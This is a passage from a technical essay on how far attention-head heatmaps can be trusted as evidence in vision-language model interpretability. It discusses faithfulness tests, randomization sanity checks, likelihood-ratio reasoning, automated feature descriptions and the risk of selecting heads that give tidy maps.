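Tan scored maps that covered whole models and were made for final answers. Nobody has published a CREG score for an attention head selected because it drives a relation feature, so Tan's results apply only indirectly to the heatmaps from LLaVA-MORE. A single head may do much better than rollout. Ma and colleagues report in *Attention in Space* that heads for spatial and relational functions are scarcer than heads for other functions. LLaVA-MORE has 32 heads per layer, so rollout would give L13H1 a weight of only 1/32 in its layer's average, and 1/64 after adding the equally weighted term for what each position keeps.

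CREG could score single heads with few changes, but not for every relation. L13H1 ranks near the top for two features, which represent "in front of" and "at the back of". These are depth relations, so no angle on the flat image corresponds to them. It would be better to start with head L5H17 and the "above" feature of layer 7, or with L13H1 on the questions about "on top of".

Measurements should determine which text position's attention the heatmap shows. Batra and colleagues average a head's attribution scores across text positions. Listing the score for each position instead would show at which word the head matters most to the feature, and the heatmap could use that word's attention. They also take the absolute value at each position before averaging, so a head that suppresses the feature can rank as high as one that activates it. The list would need to keep the signs to distinguish the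 two.

When Batra and colleagues replaced the photograph with a grey image and kept the text the same, the spatial features they tested in PaliGemma 2 lost only 8.3% of their average activation. If features in LLaVA-MORE behave similarly, many of their examples may depend mostly on the question, and the direction of the heatmaps for those examples would have little to do with the feature. Ranking examples by how much the feature's activation drops without the photograph would select more informative ones.

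With the head, word and images fixed, the experimenter could score several maps for each image:

- the head's attention weights
- each weight multiplied by what the token adds along the feature's direction
- the attention weights of the other 31 heads in the layer, as a control
- a RISE map of the feature's activation, which needs only one number from each run
- a uniform map inside the target's box

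Moving the origin to the midpoint between the two objects would remove the target's built-in advantage. A map equally bright on both objects would then have two equal peaks in opposite directions, and only a lopsided map would have a single peak. Swapping the objects' positions would show whether that peak stays with one object or on one side of the image, which a low DAE on the original images can't show.

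The scores would need far more images than a figure can hold. For Tan's gradient method, 300 photographs gave a 95% confidence interval of 50° to 61°, or about ±5.5°. With the same spread between images, five exemplars would give an interval of roughly ±43°, too wide to distinguish Transformer Attribution from a random map. VSR could supply more images, but Tan found boxes for both objects in only 21% of its true captions. At that rate, the 341 captions on which Naghashyar and colleagues tested the "above" feature would yield about 70 usable images and an interval of about ±11°.

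## Weighing a picture against a score

Readers have to judge the heatmaps from LLaVA-MORE by eye until somebody scores them, and many will find them convincing. The bright patches fall on the cup and the table, as we would expect if the head were involved in processing "on top of". The strength of this evidence depends on how often a head would produce the same map for some other reason.

### Plausible and faithful

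Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of an explanation that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people can judge only an explanation's plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

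Being useful does not make an explanation faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words in a text when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because they would trust the sensible-looking maps and reject the others, even though the colours would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

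Like Petsiuk and colleagues, they also object to testing faithfulness with human labels. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, for example, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained eleven image classifiers to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and most did so fairly well. But when they took the highest-ranked pixels of each attribution map, as many as the experts' outline contained, only 1% to 3% fell inside the outline. The outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so random pixels would do about as well. The overlap doesn't show whether the classifiers use signs outside the outline or the maps are wrong.

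Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which an experimenter can test by erasing those parts. They expect every method to fail on some inputs because an explanation simplifies the model. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. For L13H1, researchers would erase the bright patches and report the share of spatial questions on which the feature's activation falls. Researchers have not agreed on a measure. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still use several indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

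### Maps from random networks

One well-known test of heatmaps needs no human judgement. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and redrew the attribution maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones.

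"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also includes tests of networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. For one of these networks, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. Guided Backprop's maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, was harder to judge because the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

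Later work made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data. It used images containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed this version. The outcome also depends on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one common measure, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that its scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives randomization.

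Researchers have repeated the weight-randomization test on vision transformers. The attention-based maps in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) degraded severely when the attention layers were given random weights, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports low similarity between maps from before and after randomization. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depends on the measure. After randomization, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what would be expected by chance.

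Two attention maps can have a high cosine similarity and still look different as heatmaps. For example, the four-patch maps (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.28) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because all their values are positive and nearly equal. But if each map is rescaled to the full range of colours, the only bright patch is the first in one map and the last in the other.

Naghashyar and colleagues report no randomization test of their heatmaps. One could give L13H1 random query and key matrices, redraw its maps, and repeat this 20 times. The trained head would probably pass, since random matrices would pick out the cup only by chance. But a head that just finds objects would pass too, because finding objects also takes learned weights.

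*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, argues that comparison with a random network is a weak test and recommends more specific alternatives, including partly trained models. LLaVA-MORE after its first stage of training is a natural choice, because the projector had learned to handle images but the language model had not yet changed. If L13H1 already marked the cup and the table at that stage, its map would not be evidence of anything the language model learned from images.

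### How far a fitting map should move the odds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests treating explanations as hypotheses with probabilities and updating these as evidence comes in. For a heatmap, we need to know how likely a fitting map would be under each hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

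Suppose, as an invented example, that a head is equally likely to carry the relation or only track the objects. A head that carries the relation produces a fitting map 90% of the time, and a head that only tracks the objects does so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a fitting map raises the probability that the head carries the relation from 50% to only 60%.

The experimenter can then run a swap test, exchanging the two objects and checking whether the head's effect on the feature changes as it should. If a relation head passes 80% of the time and an object head 10%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8. If this result and the earlier one are independent under each hypothesis, a pass raises the odds that this is a relation head to 1.5 × 8 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

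| Result | If the head carries the relation | If it only tracks objects | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting map | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Map that does not fit | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Fitting map, swap test passed | 72% | 6% | 12 | 92% |
| Fitting map, swap test failed | 18% | 54% | 0.33 | 25% |

With these numbers, a map that doesn't fit is stronger evidence against the relation than a fitting map is for it, because both kinds of head usually produce fitting maps. A fitting map is therefore weak evidence that a head carries the objects' relation, but it can be good evidence that the head attends to the objects. If a head that has nothing to do with the objects produces a fitting map only 5% of the time, an object head is 0.6/0.05 = 12 times as likely to produce one.

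The starting odds also matter, because relation heads may be rare. If only one candidate in ten is a relation head, a fitting map raises the probability that a given candidate is one from 10% to 14%. If the candidate also passes the swap test, the probability rises to 57%.

More maps may add little. If five fitting maps were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise even odds to 88%. But suppose the 60% means that six in ten object heads track the right objects on almost every image, while the other four track something else. Later maps would then mostly repeat the information in the first, and the probability would stay close to 60% after five maps.

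The swap test may also not be independent of the map. Heads that carry only an object's height also respond to a swap, so object heads with fitting maps may pass the test more often than other object heads. If they pass 15% of the time instead of 10%, the final probability falls from 92% to 89%.

These percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by running the swap test on many heads and counting how many of the failing heads have fitting maps. Steering tests need the same comparison. On 11 pointing tasks, random heads from the same layers produced 73% of the effect that Kadir and Sonntag measured for heads selected by where they attend.

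*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether VLMs are more often right when their attention looks sharp. The study averaged the heads in each layer of LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, then measured how spread out the resulting map was and how many separate bright areas it had. Across 3,090 questions, these measures had correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 with a correct answer. A sharp map was about as common with a wrong answer as with a right one, so the ratio for this question appears to be close to 1.

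Attention still mattered to the answers. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, though hiding a random 30% might also have lowered it somewhat. Mann and colleagues measured the shape of the attention, not its location, so their result is compatible with the strong link that Chen and colleagues found between correct answers and attention to the relevant objects. Mann and colleagues did not test whether a head carries a relation, but their finding is a reason not to treat a tidy heatmap as stronger evidence than a messy one.

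### Heatmaps in automated descriptions

Naghashyar and colleagues measured the value of heatmaps once, in their pipeline for describing features automatically. For each feature, they gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, up to five of the inputs that activated it most and asked for one sentence beginning "this neuron activates for". They then asked the model which of a set of new examples matched the description. The set mixed held-out inputs that activate the feature with random pairs from VQAv2. One version of the pipeline gave the model only images and text, and the other also included heatmaps of the feature's top heads. In early results, adding the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

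F1 combines precision P, the share of accepted examples that really activate the feature, with recall R, the share of activating examples that the model accepts:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a model is shown ten activating examples and ten others, and accepts six of the first group and four of the second, its F1 is 0.6. Accepting eight and two raises it to 0.8, so a gain of 0.2 can mean four better decisions out of 20. A model that accepts all 20 examples scores 0.67 without distinguishing the two groups, and one of the published descriptions, for "top of relations", has an F1 of 0.7. Naghashyar and colleagues don't report how many examples of each kind they used, so it's unclear whether that score is much better than accepting everything.

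The gain has a more serious problem, which is that the model also sees the heatmaps when it checks the description. L13H1's maps mark the relevant objects for questions about "on top of" but not for unrelated questions. A model could learn from such maps which examples belong together, even if the description were no better than before. To find out which step the heatmaps help, the experimenter would have to separate them:

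| | Checked without heatmaps | Checked with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Described without heatmaps** | measured | not reported |
| **Described with heatmaps** | not reported | measured, about 0.2 higher |

A gain in the lower left cell would mean that the heatmaps had improved the description, while a gain only in the right-hand column would mean that they had made checking easier.

The negative examples are also too easy. A random VQAv2 question might be about the colour of a bus. The descriptions "one object on top of another", "one object under another" and "where things are" would all separate most spatial examples from questions like that, so a high F1 can't show which description is correct. Better negatives would show the same objects in the reverse relation. A language model had trouble with Gu and colleagues' pairs of similar images, so scores would probably be lower with these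 negatives.

Even a high score on a fair test would need a baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text-only language models with random weights. In many settings, automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). The gain of 0.2 is a reason to run the fuller experiment, but it does not yet measure how much we can learn about a feature from a heatmap.

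### Choosing heads for tidy maps

Some methods produce concentrated maps because they select heads with concentrated attention. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) needed to show people what the image tokens of the VLM Gemma-3-4B represent in order to label the features active on those tokens. They kept the heads with the lowest average entropy in each of the last few layers of the vision encoder. They calculated entropy with the formula that Kang and colleagues used for clusters, but applied it to the attention weights themselves. A head that attends equally to 100 patches has an entropy of about 4.6, compared with about 1.4 for one that attends equally to four. They then averaged the selected heads within each layer and combined the layers by attention rollout.

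This is a reasonable way to make a legible picture, but readers can't conclude from it that the encoder's attention is concentrated, because the method dropped the heads with diffuse attention. Yang and colleagues add that even these maps sometimes fail to mark the relevant regions. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a milder choice, keeping all the heads in a band of layers but giving more weight to those with concentrated attention. For each head, it also subtracts the attention coming from the rest of the prompt, which removes patches that are bright whatever the word.

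A researcher who picks the best map from many heads can find one that marks the right objects even when no head is connected to the feature. Suppose each of the 32 heads in a layer has a 10% chance of marking the right objects by accident. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. A researcher who searches the layer will therefore almost always find such a map, so the likelihood ratio of the map they print is barely above 1.

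Neuroscience has a famous case of the same error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis, they tested a very large number of places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that study.

Naghashyar and colleagues chose their heads by attribution score, so this problem is smaller for them. They still face it if they prefer one attribution method because its maps look cleaner, or if they print only the clearest examples. A researcher can avoid it by setting rules in advance for choosing the head, the reading position and the images, then publishing maps for all of those images.

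### When the map and the score disagree

A map and an attribution score can agree or disagree, which gives four cases with different explanations and different next steps.

| Map | Score | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | High | The head reads from the objects and affects the feature, but may carry only their identity or location | Patch in the head's output from an image with the objects exchanged |
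| Fits | Low | The head tracks the objects for another purpose, or the score missed its effect | Patch the head itself, alone and together with the top heads |
| Does not fit | High | The head uses the text, the background or patches with large values, or the score is wrong | Patch the head itself, then map what each token adds along the feature's direction |
| Does not fit | Low | The head probably plays no part | Patch a random sample of such heads to see how many the score missed |

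When a head's attention map fits the spatial relation but its attribution patching score is low, the score may be wrong, because attribution patching misses some heads. Patching the head directly shows whether the estimate was wrong. Even this exact test can miss a head that has a backup, so the experimenter should also patch the head together with the top-scoring heads.

When a head's score is high but its map doesn't fit, the map may be misleading. It may show attention from the wrong word of the question, or the head may collect a little information from each of many dark background patches. Discarding such a head because its map looks bad would remove the cases in which the model works differently from how people expect.

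The figures by Naghashyar and colleagues show heads at the top of the ranking with fitting maps and heads at the bottom without them. They don't show how common it is for a high-scoring head to lack a fitting map or for a low-scoring head to have one. Suppose that, of the 512 heads in layers 0 to 15, 12 have high scores, and ten of these have fitting maps. Of the remaining 500, suppose 50 have fitting maps. The published figures could look the same, since most low-scoring heads would still have poor maps. Yet 50 of the 60 heads with fitting maps would have low scores, so a reader who picked a head by its map would usually pick one with little effect on the feature. Plotting how well each head's map fits against its attribution score would provide the actual counts.

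### What pictures do better

An attribution score gives each head one number per feature. Head L13H1 could get the same number whether it read from the cup, the cup's shadow or a second cup at the back of the room. Only a map shows where in the image the head read, and that can suggest an explanation nobody had thought to test. If a model wrongly answers that the cup is left of the bottle, and the map is bright on the second cup, the experimenter can cover that cup and repeat the question.

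In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool that runs an SAE on the vision encoder. It multiplies each feature's activation at each patch by the attention from an answer word to that patch, averaged over all layers and heads, and ranks the features by the sum over patches. The user can then switch features off and see whether the answer changes.

In one case, LLaVA-Next-8B was asked whether an elderly person was sitting or standing, and it wrongly answered "sitting". The map was bright on the person's walking frame, and the active features included ones for wheelchairs and for sitting. The map and these features suggested an explanation for the error, which Lim and colleagues tested by removing the features. The answer changed to "standing".

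In another case, the question was whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. The model answered "surface", although its attention map highlighted the hand and a feature for knitted gloves was active. A reader who saw only the map would have expected the right answer. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model failed to connect the gloves with the word "hand". It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten" instead. The new wording also hints at the answer, so a fairer test would use the same wording on a picture where the cup is on a table and a mitten lies nearby.

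Lim and colleagues present three such cases and note that their tool does not scale directly to large automated experiments. The cases therefore don't show how often an explanation suggested by a map survives an ablation. But one odd map, such as a bright patch on a walking frame, is enough to justify an ablation, because someone looking for an explanation to test doesn't need a representative sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements for this reason.
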